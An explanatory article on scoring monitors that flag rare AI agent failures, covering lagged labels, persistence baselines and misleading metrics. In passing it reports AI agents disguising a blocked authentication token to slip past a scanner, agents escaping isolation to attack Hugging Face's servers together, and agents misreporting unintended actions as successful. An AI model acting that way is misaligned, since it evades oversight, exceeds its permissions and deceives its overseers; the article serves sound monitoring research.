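# Lagged labels and feedback loops in the monitoring of rare AI failures

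## What are past outcomes and past alerts, and why do monitors use them?

An AI failure monitor is a program that watches AI systems and raises an alert when one seems to be doing something it should not, such as deleting data without permission or using credentials that its task does not cover. These failures are rare, but they tend to persist. An agent with a faulty instruction on Monday often still has it on Tuesday because nobody has removed the cause. Designers therefore have a reason to give a monitor the record of yesterday's outcomes and alerts, since it can help the monitor detect today's failures.

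Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents and checks each of them once a day. Its monitor receives each agent's activity log for the day and a note of whether the agent failed the day before. Suppose also that the monitor learned in training to ignore the log and repeat the note, so it flags exactly the agents that failed the day before. With the figures at the end of this section, it would catch about four in five failing days, and about four in five of its alerts would be right. But it would miss the first day of every failure, because the note would not yet record one, so it would only flag failures the company already had on file. An operator who looked only at the overall scores would miss this problem and think the monitor was good.

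### What a monitor observes and decides

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a user's machine. By default, it asked for approval before such steps, and users accepted 93% of the requests (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). After enough clicking, people stop paying close attention. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), which hands these approvals to a classifier, a model that sorts each action into "allow" or "block". Auto mode is now the default on four of the company's subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

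The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are its commands to other software. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile text. Reading files and editing inside the project skip the classifier. Before any other action runs, a fast filter gives a yes or a no, and if it flags the action, the model reasons at more length before the final decision.

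Claude Code uses past alerts by counting blocked actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user. The count includes mistaken blocks, so three false alarms in a row have the same effect as three blocked dangerous actions. Past approvals can also affect the classifier's decisions. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In some cases, a single earlier approval of a similar action had changed the decision.

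The longer an agent runs, the more history a monitor can use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work for hours, days or weeks. A scanner once blocked this model after detecting an authentication token (a string that grants access to a system). The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running. A monitor that checks one action at a time can approve each of these steps. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the trajectory (the full sequence of actions so far). This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

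OpenAI later built this into a system of several layers, set out in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the layers. Classifiers that use little compute screen the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can go back through transcripts from earlier in the work. For sensitive workloads, a last layer adds network logs and information from previous incidents, and the investigating agent uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. Earlier events therefore directly affect whether a person is alerted to current behavior. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the system covers most internal and external deployments of OpenAI's frontier models, including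 every internal deployment that uses tools.

Past alerts can also guide slower decisions. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour across training steps and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

Some monitors forecast failures. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 agent trajectories, tests this ability by cutting off each harmful trajectory before its first openly unethical step, so the monitor has to infer from the innocent-looking beginning how the run will end. A daily monitor that is given yesterday's record falls between forecasting and detection, since it can use that record, today's evidence, or both.

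### Outcomes, episodes and onsets

In the systems above, history consists of transcripts, counts of blocks and incident files, but one digit per agent per day is enough to show the problem. This digit, the *outcome* or *label*, is 1 if the agent failed that day and 0 if it did not. The table shows one agent's outcomes over ten days, along with a monitor's alerts and the company's own records.

| Day | True outcome | Kind of day | Alert | Recorded outcome |
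|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | quiet | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | quiet | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | onset | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | continuation | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | continuation | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | quiet | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | quiet | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | onset (relapse) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | continuation | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | quiet | 0 | 0 |

An *episode* is an unbroken run of failing days in one agent. This agent has two, on days 3 to 5 and on days 8 and 9. The *onset* is the first day of an episode, and each later day is a *continuation*. A *relapse* is an onset in an agent that has failed before, usually recently, so day 8 is a relapse. Relapses matter because a monitor that uses more than one day of history may have some warning of them, whereas the agent's own record contains no warning of the onset on day 3.

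A *lagged label* is an earlier day's outcome used as an input for a later day. With a lag of one day, the monitor receives day 3's outcome on day 4.

### True outcomes, recorded outcomes and alerts

"Yesterday's failure status" can mean any of three columns in the table, and people often don't specify which. The true outcome is what the agent did, whether or not anyone noticed. The recorded outcome is what the company has on file about it. An *alert*, or *flag*, is the monitor's output when it classifies the agent as failing, and it may be wrong.

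Here the company's staff investigate only when an alert arrives. They confirm the failures on days 4 and 5, find nothing wrong on day 6, and never learn of the second episode. On day 7, the monitor would therefore receive a 1 if its input is the previous day's alert, and a 0 if its input is the previous day's true or recorded outcome. On day 9, it would receive a 1 if its input is the true outcome, and a 0 if its input is either of the other two columns.

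Real cases show each of these gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, so they could not have raised an alert when this grave failure began. Records that are kept can still be wrong. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that take an action nobody intended and then report that the task went fine. If the log entry is based on the agent's report, the log will show a 0 for a day when the agent failed.

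Automatic labelling does not remove the difficulty. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) cites work on network traffic in which labelling tools had error rates close to 100% for certain applications. That figure is extreme and comes from another field, but it is a good reason not to assume that the labels in a database are correct.

The gap also affects published test results. Anthropic tested its deployed classifier on 52 real dangerous actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was later flagged. The classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also excludes dangerous actions that neither people nor tools noticed, so the 17% describes only the kinds of failure that had already been noticed.

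Designers would like to use the true outcome, but they rarely have it. They usually train on the recorded outcome, which may arrive late. In live operation, the monitor's past alerts are a tempting substitute because the monitor produces them itself and they are always available. However, relying on them causes other problems.

### The usual scores

The alerts in the table fall on days 4, 5 and 6, and two of those three are failing days. *Precision* is the share of alerts that fall on failing days, here 2/3. *Recall* is the share of failing days that the monitor flags, here 2/5. The false-negative rate, which Anthropic reports, is one minus recall. The *false positive rate* is the share of quiet days that the monitor flags, here 1/5. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 1/2.

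Two further scores apply to monitors that give each case a number instead of a yes or no. *AUC* is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing case ranks above a randomly chosen quiet one, with ties counting half. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

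All of these scores treat day 3 and day 4 alike, because flagging the second day of an episode counts as much as flagging the first. *Onset recall* distinguishes the two days because it is the share of episodes that the monitor flags on their first day. In the table it is 0 out of 2.

The choice of column also affects recall. The same alerts have 100% recall against the recorded outcomes, because the files contain only the failures that the alerts revealed.

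The mix of cases in a test set can also raise a score. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used F1 to measure how well language models' judgments of whether another model had misbehaved matched human experts' labels. Her test set had a larger share of problematic conversations than real traffic does. This is sensible when problems are rare, but precision will normally be higher on such a set than in use.

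*PreAct-Bench* pairs each ethical trajectory with an unethical one. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, scored an F1 of 0.667 in all five domains. A monitor that flags everything gets the same score on evenly split data, because its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1. Human annotators averaged 0.907, and Qwen3Guard-8B, a larger model trained specifically for safety screening, scored 0.222. The small model's score is much higher than Qwen3Guard-8B's, but it probably reflects no detection at all.

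### The running example

The company introduced earlier has 1,000 deployments and observes them for 100 days, which makes 100,000 deployment-days (one deployment on one day). After a quiet day, a deployment fails with probability *a* = 0.002, the *onset probability*. After a failing day, it fails again with probability *b* = 0.80, the *continuation probability*. A failure yesterday therefore raises the chance of failure today from 0.2% to 80%, a factor of 400, so a monitor should use yesterday's outcome unless there is a reason not to. The *lag-one autocorrelation*, which is the correlation between one day's outcome and the next, measures the *persistence* of failure. Here it is *b* − *a* = 0.798.

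The long-run failure rate *p* follows from a balance. A failing day comes either after a quiet day, with probability (1 − *p*)*a*, or after a failing day, with probability *pb*. In the long run these must add up to *p* itself:

*p* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, and so *p* = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*) = 0.002 / 0.202 ≈ 0.0099.

About 990 of the 100,000 deployment-days, or 0.99%, are failing days. Onsets make up 100,000 × (1 − *p*) × *a* ≈ 198 of these, and continuations 100,000 × *p* × *b* ≈ 792. An episode ends after each failing day with probability 1 − *b* = 0.2, so it lasts 1/0.2 = 5 days on average, but one episode in five lasts a single day and about one in nine lasts more than ten.

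On a typical day, about ten of the 1,000 deployments are failing, two of which began failing that day. About 812 deployments never fail during the 100 days. A company with ten deployments would see a new failure about once every 50 days, which is consistent with what *How we measure alignment* says, that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

Rarity also means that a monitor with a low false positive rate can still raise many false alerts for each correct one. On real traffic, the full pipeline behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A daily monitor with the same 0.4% false positive rate and the same 83% recall would raise about 822 correct alerts and 396 false ones in the running example, a precision of 67%. Anthropic's fast filter alone, with a false positive rate of 8.5% and a false negative rate of 6.6%, would raise more than 8,400 false alerts,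 and only about one in ten of its alerts would be correct. These rates were measured on single actions, not days, so applying them to a daily monitor only illustrates the size of the effect.

The values of *a* and *b* are illustrative and were not measured on a real fleet. The model also assumes that all deployments are alike and fail independently, that a deployment's chance of failing today depends only on its outcome yesterday, and that the process had reached its long-run rate before day 1. A faulty model update that hits a hundred deployments on the same morning would violate the independence assumption, and relapses would violate the assumption that only yesterday matters. The split between new and old failures requires fewer assumptions. In the long run, a share *b* of all failing days are continuations of a failure from the day before, whatever the value of *a*. The copy rule, which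 forecasts that today's outcome will equal yesterday's, therefore has a recall of *b* and an onset recall of zero.

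## How much does yesterday's outcome raise the usual scores?

In the running example, the copy rule has an F1 of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.90, even though its onset recall is zero. Both scores follow from the onset probability *a* and the continuation probability *b*.

### The copy rule's scores

Every deployment-day belongs to one of four groups, depending on what the deployment did yesterday and what it does today.

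| Yesterday | Today | Share of deployment-days | Number in the example | Copy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| failing | failing | *pb* | 792 | hit |
| failing | quiet | *p*(1 − *b*) | 198 | false alarm |
| quiet | failing | (1 − *p*)*a* | 198 | miss |
| quiet | quiet | (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) | 98,812 | correctly silent |

In the long run, episodes end as often as they begin, so *p*(1 − *b*) = (1 − *p*)*a*. For each episode, the copy rule misses only the first day and raises one false alarm, on the day after the last.

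The rule raises alerts on a share *p* of deployment-days, the same share that are failing. Precision and recall therefore both equal *pb*/*p* = *b*, and so does their harmonic mean, F1. The false positive rate is *p*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*), which equals *a* by the balance above. The *true skill statistic* is recall minus the false positive rate, here *b* − *a*. This equals the lag-one autocorrelation, *r*, which is 0.798 in the example.

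AUC is the probability that a monitor ranks a random failing case above a random quiet one, with ties counted as half. A yes-or-no monitor ranks the failing case higher if it flags only that case, and ties the two if it flags both or neither. With recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, AUC is therefore *R*(1 − *F*) + ½[*RF* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *F*)], which simplifies to (1 + *R* − *F*)/2. For the copy rule, *R* − *F* = *r*, so AUC is (1 + *r*)/2, or 0.899.

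Accuracy, the share of all deployment-days that a monitor classifies correctly, is 99.6%, only slightly better than the 99.0% that a monitor would get by never raising an alert. Tornado forecasting had the same problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley reported that over 95% of his forecasts were correct, a figure that included his forecasts of no tornado (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). As events become rarer, accuracy approaches the share of event-free cases in which a monitor raises no alert (Nikolopoulos, 2025, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*).

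The Brier score needs a standard of comparison. Meteorologists often use *climatology*, which means forecasting the long-run rate every day. Forecasting *p* every day gives an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The copy rule is wrong by a full 1 on its misses and false alarms, a share 2*p*(1 − *b*) of all days. Since 1 − *p* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *r*), the ratio of the two errors is 2(1 − *r*). One minus this ratio is the copy rule's *Brier skill*:

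Brier skill of the copy rule = 2*r* − 1 = 0.596.

The skill is negative when *r* is below one half. With no persistence, copying yesterday's outcome has twice the squared error of climatology, so its root-mean-square error is √2 times as large. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives the same factor for weather forecasts that predict the distant future by copying the present state.

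A monitor can use yesterday's outcome better than the copy rule does by forecasting a failure probability of *b* after a failing day and *a* after a quiet one. The two forecasts differ by *r*, so the variance of the forecast is *p*(1 − *p*)*r*². A forecast equal to the true conditional probability reduces the squared error by the forecast's variance, so the Brier skill is *r*², or 0.637. This skill exceeds the copy rule's by (1 − *r*)², which is never negative.

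Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) derive the general form of this forecast in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*. The forecast puts weight *r* on the last observation and 1 − *r* on the long-run mean *p*. With a last observation of 1 the formula gives *r* + (1 − *r*)*p* = *b*, and with 0 it gives (1 − *r*)*p* = *a*. So the mixture of copying and climatology is the best forecast that yesterday's outcome alone allows. It assigns the same 0.2% to every deployment that was quiet yesterday, so it cannot pick out the two that fail today.

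### A monitor without memory

Suppose a monitor receives only today's activity log and flags 60% of failing days, whether the failure is new or continuing, and 0.5% of quiet days. It would find about 119 of the 198 onsets. The table compares it with the copy rule and with a combined monitor that alerts whenever either of the two would.

| | Copy rule | No memory | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 792 | 594 | 911 |
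| False alarms | 198 | 495 | 692 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| True skill statistic | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Brier skill | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Onsets found | 0 | 119 | 119 |

The copy rule beats the monitor without memory on every row except the last. The third column is perhaps more worrying, because the combined monitor catches everything the copy rule catches and 119 new failures, yet its F1 is ten points lower than the copy rule's.

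The reason is the false alarms. On deployments that were quiet yesterday, the combined monitor raises about 613 alerts in 100 days, and 119 of them, or 19%, are right. Extra alerts raise F1 only if their precision exceeds half the current F1, here 40%. (F1 equals twice the hits divided by the sum of failing days and alerts, so each new alert adds one to the denominator and, if it is right, two to the numerator.) They raise accuracy only if their precision exceeds 50%. An engineer who tunes the combined monitor for F1 will therefore suppress most or all of its alerts on quiet deployments, unless the logs make much more precise alerts possible. Catching one more failure a day may be worth six extra alerts, but that depends on how much harm a failure does, which F1 doesn't take into account.

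The true skill statistic has the opposite weakness. Extra alerts raise it whenever their precision exceeds *p*, so in the example it would still rise with almost 99 false alarms per new failure. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, warn that many flare papers report values above 0.8 without mentioning that most of the alarms are false.

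Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, found the same conflict between overall scores and new events in real records. They forecast the next day's answers to 45 questionnaire items about intensive-care patients in Mannheim. Copying the previous day's answers was right for 96.19% of 281,952 test entries, with an F1 of 0.87 averaged over items, and by construction it was wrong on every entry that changed. They relate any model's accuracy to the copy rule's by an exact identity. Write *c* for the share of entries that change, *G* for the model's accuracy on those, and *E* for the share of unchanged entries on which the model wrongly forecasts a change. Then

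model's accuracy − copy rule's accuracy = *cG* − (1 − *c*)*E*.

In their data *c* is 3.81%, so a one-point change in *E* affects accuracy about 25 times as much as a one-point change in *G*. A recurrent neural network with no built-in copying got 20.7% of the changed entries right, the most of any model in their main comparison. But it also altered 3.7% of the stable entries, and its accuracy dropped to 93.4%. Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecaster fine-tuned on these records, gave the same answer as the copy rule on all but two entries. In the running example, only 0.4% of deployment-days differ from the day before, so the ratio is about 250 to 1.

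The copy rule's lead grows when failures are rarer. If *a* falls to 0.0002, a tenth of its former value, and *b* stays at 0.80, the copy rule's F1 also stays at 0.80, because its false alarms occur only after real failures and become rarer in proportion. The monitor without memory still flags 0.5% of quiet days, so it now raises about 500 false alarms against 60 hits. Its F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.18, even though it distinguishes failing logs from quiet ones as well as before.

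### What a high AUC can hide

Many monitors give each deployment a risk score, so comparing yes-or-no rules does not show how these monitors would perform. Suppose such a monitor has yesterday's outcome and today's log, and ranks every deployment that failed yesterday above every one that did not. Because *b* and *a* differ by a factor of 400, a trained monitor will often do roughly this. Let A₁ be its AUC among deployments that failed yesterday, and A₀ its AUC among those that did not. A₀ measures the ability that matters for onsets.

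Take a failing case and a quiet case at random again. The failing case follows a failing day with probability *b*, and the quiet case follows a quiet day with probability 1 − *a*. Both hold for a share *b*(1 − *a*) of pairs, and the monitor ranks all of these correctly with no help from the log. In a share *ab*, both cases follow a failing day, and the monitor is right with probability A₁. In a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), both follow a quiet day, and it is right with probability A₀. The remaining pairs set an onset against a deployment that has just recovered, and the monitor always gets those wrong. So

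pooled AUC = *b*(1 − *a*) + *ab*A₁ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)A₀.

With the example's numbers, the pooled AUC is 0.7984 + 0.0016 A₁ + 0.1996 A₀. If A₁ is 0.5, a monitor that ranks previously quiet deployments by chance has a pooled AUC of 0.90. A monitor with an A₀ of 0.9, which would be very useful, has a pooled AUC of 0.98. Even a monitor with an A₀ of zero, which ranks every onset in that group below every deployment that stayed quiet, would have a pooled AUC of 0.80.

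The weight on A₀ is close to 1 − *b*, so the longer failures last, the less the pooled AUC reflects performance on new ones. If failures lasted 20 days on average instead of five, *b* would be 0.95, and improving from chance to perfect performance on new failures would raise the pooled AUC by about 0.025.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate the general problem with two imaginary islands, one warmer than the other. The weather on each is completely unpredictable, so a forecaster can do no better than draw at random from that island's climate. When Hamill and Juras pooled the two islands' forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero, both the Brier score and AUC showed positive skill, which grew as they set the two climates further apart. They also note that pooling shrinks the difference between good and mediocre forecasts, which is the same effect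 as the compression from 0.5–0.9 to 0.90–0.98 above.

Deployments that failed yesterday and deployments that did not are like the two islands, with base rates of 80% and 0.2%. The analogy is imperfect because an island's climate is fixed and known, whereas the list of currently failing deployments changes daily and has some value to an operator. But we can still follow Hamill and Juras's recommendation to score each group separately and, if someone needs a single number, average the results in proportion to group size. The copy rule then has an AUC of 0.50 in both groups and the monitor without memory has 0.80 in both, so the order of the two monitors reverses.

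Groupings other than yesterday's state can also raise a pooled score. Fracarolli and Riezler tested how well a model could rank questionnaire entries by their chance of changing, and its pooled AUC was 0.83. Ranking entries by how often each item usually changes, with no information about the patient, gave 0.79. Within single items, the model's AUC was 0.65. An AI monitor could similarly raise its pooled AUC by learning which kinds of agent fail often.

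### Skill measured against persistence

If copying earns so much, an obvious repair is to subtract it. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather researchers, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as chance, persistence or climatology. In the form that *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* sets out, a skill score expresses the gain over the reference as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring:

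skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score).

A perfect Brier score is zero, so for Brier scores this is the same one-minus-ratio as before. The result depends heavily on the reference. Murphy (1992) argues in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that the fair reference is the most accurate naive method available. He shows that the best mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either, and that using it as the reference lowers skill scores. He complains that meteorologists had known of the mixture's advantage for about 30 years and had hardly changed their practice. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* identifies the lag autocorrelation as the main guide to choosing a reference. In the two-state model, the copy rule is a stronger reference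 than climatology when *r* exceeds one half, and the mixture is at least as strong as both at any *r*.

Persistence, which forecasts that the previous observation will repeat, is also a hard baseline to beat in AI evaluation. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) forecasts language models' monthly results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Persistence had a mean absolute error of 0.085, compared with 0.155 for the historical mean.

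The table shows all three references applied to the running example and adds two monitors. The first, a *recovery detector*, copies yesterday's outcome but also uses today's log to detect 60% of the deployments that have stopped failing. It never mistakes a deployment that is still failing for one that has stopped. The second monitor converts yesterday's outcome and the alerts of the monitor without memory into correct probabilities of failure. After a quiet day, the probability is 19% with an alert and 0.08% without one. After a failing day, it is 99.8% with an alert and 62% without one.

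| Monitor | Skill against long-run rate | Skill against copy rule | Skill against mixture | Onset recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy rule | 0.60 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Mixture (*b* or *a*) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| No memory, yes or no | 0.09 | −1.25 | −1.50 | 0.60 |
| Recovery detector | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Yesterday and log, as probabilities | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

(Onset recall in the last row assumes that staff investigate whenever the probability reaches 19%.)

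A stricter reference exposes copying. The copy rule has negative skill when measured against the mixture, and a monitor that has learned only *a* and *b* has zero skill. Mittermaier (2008), in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, calls persistence "a sterner test" than a random reference for this reason. She adds a drawback, which is that the test's difficulty varies with the persistence of whatever is being forecast. A monitor's skill could fall from one month to the next merely because repairs had slowed and episodes had grown longer, which makes copying more accurate.

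A monitor can have positive skill against persistence without finding new failures. The recovery detector has the highest skill in the table under every reference, but its onset recall is zero. This is possible because the Brier score improves when a monitor correctly forecasts either the start or the end of a failure. The last monitor does find onsets, but only about two fifths of its improvement over the mixture comes from deployments that were quiet yesterday. The rest comes from better forecasts of which old failures will continue. A monitor with negative skill can still be useful. The monitor without memory finds 119 new failures, even though its skill is −1.50 because it treats weak evidence as certain and lacks yesterday's record.

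An operator who wants to know about new failures therefore has to count them. Onset recall does this directly, but it needs an accompanying false positive rate, measured on previously quiet deployments, because a monitor that flags everything has an onset recall of one.

### Where the two-state model fails

Most of the one-day formulas do not need the full model. Those for precision, recall, the true skill statistic and the pooled AUC depend only on counts of pairs of consecutive days, so they hold in any long record where about as many episodes end as begin, whatever happened two days earlier. Camporeale and Berger's results for predicting solar flares by copying the previous day's outcome match these formulas to two decimals, although the sun's flare rate rises and falls over an 11-year cycle.

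*Memory longer than one day* matters when the label is late. In the two-state model, the correlation between outcomes *h* days apart is *r* to the power *h*. A label that arrives three days late has a correlation of 0.51 with today's outcome, and copying it is barely better than forecasting the long-run rate. Real persistence can fade more slowly, so a late label can keep raising the scores for much longer than the model implies. For flares of moderate strength, the true skill statistic of copying was 0.46 after one day, 0.41 after two and 0.36 after three, while a two-state chain with the same first value would give 0.21 after two days and 0.10 after three.

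*Unequal deployments* are a more serious problem because they can't be detected from one-day counts. Suppose 990 of the company's deployments never fail and the other ten have a lasting defect that makes each fail with probability 0.8 on any given day, independently of the day before. Averaged over the fleet, the probability of a failure is 0.80 after a failing day and 0.0016 after a quiet day. These figures are almost the same as in the running example, and so are the copy rule's scores, even though failing one day doesn't make any deployment more likely to fail the next. The fleet would have about 160 onsets in 100 days, and all but ten would be relapses. A monitor that flagged every deployment with a failure on record would catch the relapses on their first day without any logs. Its onset recall would be about 0.94, even though it would miss the first failure of all ten defective deployments.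 When a monitor receives a long history as input, onset recall therefore has to be reported separately for first failures and relapses.

*Changing rates* can leave F1 unchanged even when failures surge. Suppose a faulty update makes 100 healthy deployments fail on one morning, and these episodes last five days on average like the others. The copy rule misses all 100 onsets, catches the roughly 400 failing days that follow, and raises 100 false alarms when the episodes end. Its totals become 1,192 hits, 298 misses and 298 false alarms, and its F1 is still 0.80. If the episodes are still running when the record stops, recall falls below precision, because the false alarms at their end have not yet occurred. Slow changes in the rate can also raise AUC. Hamill and Juras expect seasons to distort pooled scores just as islands do, so a monitor can gain AUC by giving higher risk scores in months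 with more failures, even if its scores don't separate the deployments that will fail from the rest.

The scores also depend on which cases are in the test set. In the questionnaire data, 68.5% of the scored entries followed automatically from a more general answer, such as "no organ dysfunction". Leaving those out lowered the copy rule's accuracy from 96.19% to 94.04%. In the running example, leaving out the 812 deployments that never fail would lower the rule's accuracy from 99.6% to about 97.9%. Its F1 would remain 0.80, because F1 does not count correct predictions of no failure.

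## When is a past outcome a fair input, and when is it leakage?

The formulas so far assume persistence. In real records, persistence can come from the failures themselves, from lasting differences between deployments, from a cause that affects many deployments at once, or from how people keep the records. Any of these makes yesterday's outcome predictive and raises the usual scores. Whether a monitor can fairly use that outcome depends on whether it was recorded before the monitor had to decide, and on how much of the answer it already contained.

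### Failures that cause failures, and units that fail often

Suppose an agent fails on Monday by deleting a configuration file, then fails again on Tuesday by working around the missing file without permission. The second failure would not have happened without the first. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls this *true state dependence*, meaning that an otherwise identical individual who had not experienced the event would behave differently afterwards. He contrasts it with *heterogeneity*, where individuals differ in some unmeasured way that affects how often they experience the event. Past events then predict future ones only because they show which individuals are prone to them, a pattern he calls *spurious* state dependence.

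Heckman explains the difference with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball means that the event occurs. If people's urns contain different but fixed mixtures, a person's past draws help predict future draws because they are evidence of the mixture, but they don't change it. If each red ball drawn adds more red balls to the urn, drawing one makes later red draws more likely.

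The fleet with ten defective deployments, described earlier, was an extreme case of heterogeneity. Take a milder two-group fleet of 1,000 deployments, in which 950 sound ones fail on 0.2% of days and 50 poor ones on 16% of days, each day independently of the day before. The overall failure rate is (950 × 0.002 + 50 × 0.16) / 1,000 = 0.99%, the same as in the running example. On an average day there are 9.9 failures, and 8 of them are in the poor group. A deployment that failed yesterday is therefore a poor one with probability 8/9.9, or 81%, and its chance of failing today is

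0.81 × 16% + 0.19 × 0.2% ≈ 13%.

A deployment that did not fail yesterday has a 0.87% chance of failing today. One that did fail is 15 times as likely to fail today, although no failure has any effect on the next. If a monitor already had data on which deployments were poor, yesterday's outcome would not improve its predictions.

One sign of heterogeneity is that the correlation between outcomes does not fade over time. In the two-group fleet, the correlation between two outcomes of the same deployment is 0.12 whether they are one day or fifty days apart. In the two-state model of the running example, it falls from 0.80 after one day to 0.10 after ten. However, a correlation can fade even when failures do not cause later failures. Heckman describes another urn, in which someone replaces a random part of the contents after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws are still informative,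 but become less so over time. Similarly, a faulty instruction that stays in place until somebody removes it can cause failures on both Monday and Tuesday without Monday's failure contributing to Tuesday's.

To separate the two explanations, Heckman considers a regression of each person's present state on his or her past states. If the regression pools everyone under a single intercept, lasting differences between people appear as an effect of the past. In his data on married women's employment, past work did affect present work among women beyond childbearing age, even after he allowed for such differences, but methods that handled the differences poorly exaggerated the effect dramatically. Pooling also understates the effects of other causes, in his case the number of children. A monitor fitted to pooled data from a fleet of agents could similarly put too much weight on yesterday's outcome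 and too little on, say, the permissions an agent holds.

The lagged label is still a fair input to a forecast on the same fleet. The cause of repeated failures matters when somebody acts on the forecast or changes the fleet. If failures cause more failures, a quick repair prevents later ones. But if 50 deployments are poor, cleaning up after each failure leaves their risk of failing the next day at 16%, and the company has to replace them. After that, a monitor trained on the old fleet will still forecast a 13% risk after a failing day, when the correct figure is 0.2%.

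### One cause, many records

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, many agents failed together. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated effort that lasted several days. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed beforehand that a few agents had broken out separately. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, so an analyst would naturally have treated their records as independent.

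A table with one row per agent would contain 700 failures, but they would not be independent, because the agents were in contact and worked together. Anyone who learned that one agent had joined the attack would have had good reason to suspect the rest.

This affects how much we can learn about a monitor from the records. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of the 700. If the records were independent, the 95% interval for its recall would extend about 3.6 percentage points either side. If the monitor's results on any two of the agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured recall is 1 + 699ρ times as large. When ρ is 0.1, that factor is about 71, so the 700 records give about as much precision as ten independent ones, and the interval widens to about 30 points either side. Even that interval applies only to attacks like this one. The incident is a single case for judging how the monitor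 would cope with a different joint attack.

A shared cause can also dominate onset recall. The running example has 198 onsets, of which the monitor without memory catches 119. If an incident of this size added 700 onsets, onset recall would be 91% if the monitor caught all of them and 13% if it caught none. Counting the incident as one event would give 60% either way, which would hide whether the monitor caught the worst failure of the period. An operator therefore needs both counts, by deployment and by cause.

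When failures share causes, other agents' records become more useful because they may contain a warning of an agent's first failure, which its own record does not. If 30 deployments failed yesterday instead of the usual 10, a monitor may reasonably raise its estimate of failure risk for the remaining 970, provided the count was available in time.

### Persistence that the records create

Some dashboards use the label "any failure in the last seven days". Suppose failures are completely independent from day to day, and let *s* be the chance of a quiet day. The label is 0 when seven days in a row were quiet, which has probability *s*⁷. Two consecutive labels are both 0 when eight days in a row were quiet, which has probability *s*⁸. The lag-one autocorrelation of the label is therefore

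(*s*⁸ − *s*¹⁴) / (*s*⁷ − *s*¹⁴) = (*s* − *s*⁷) / (1 − *s*⁷).

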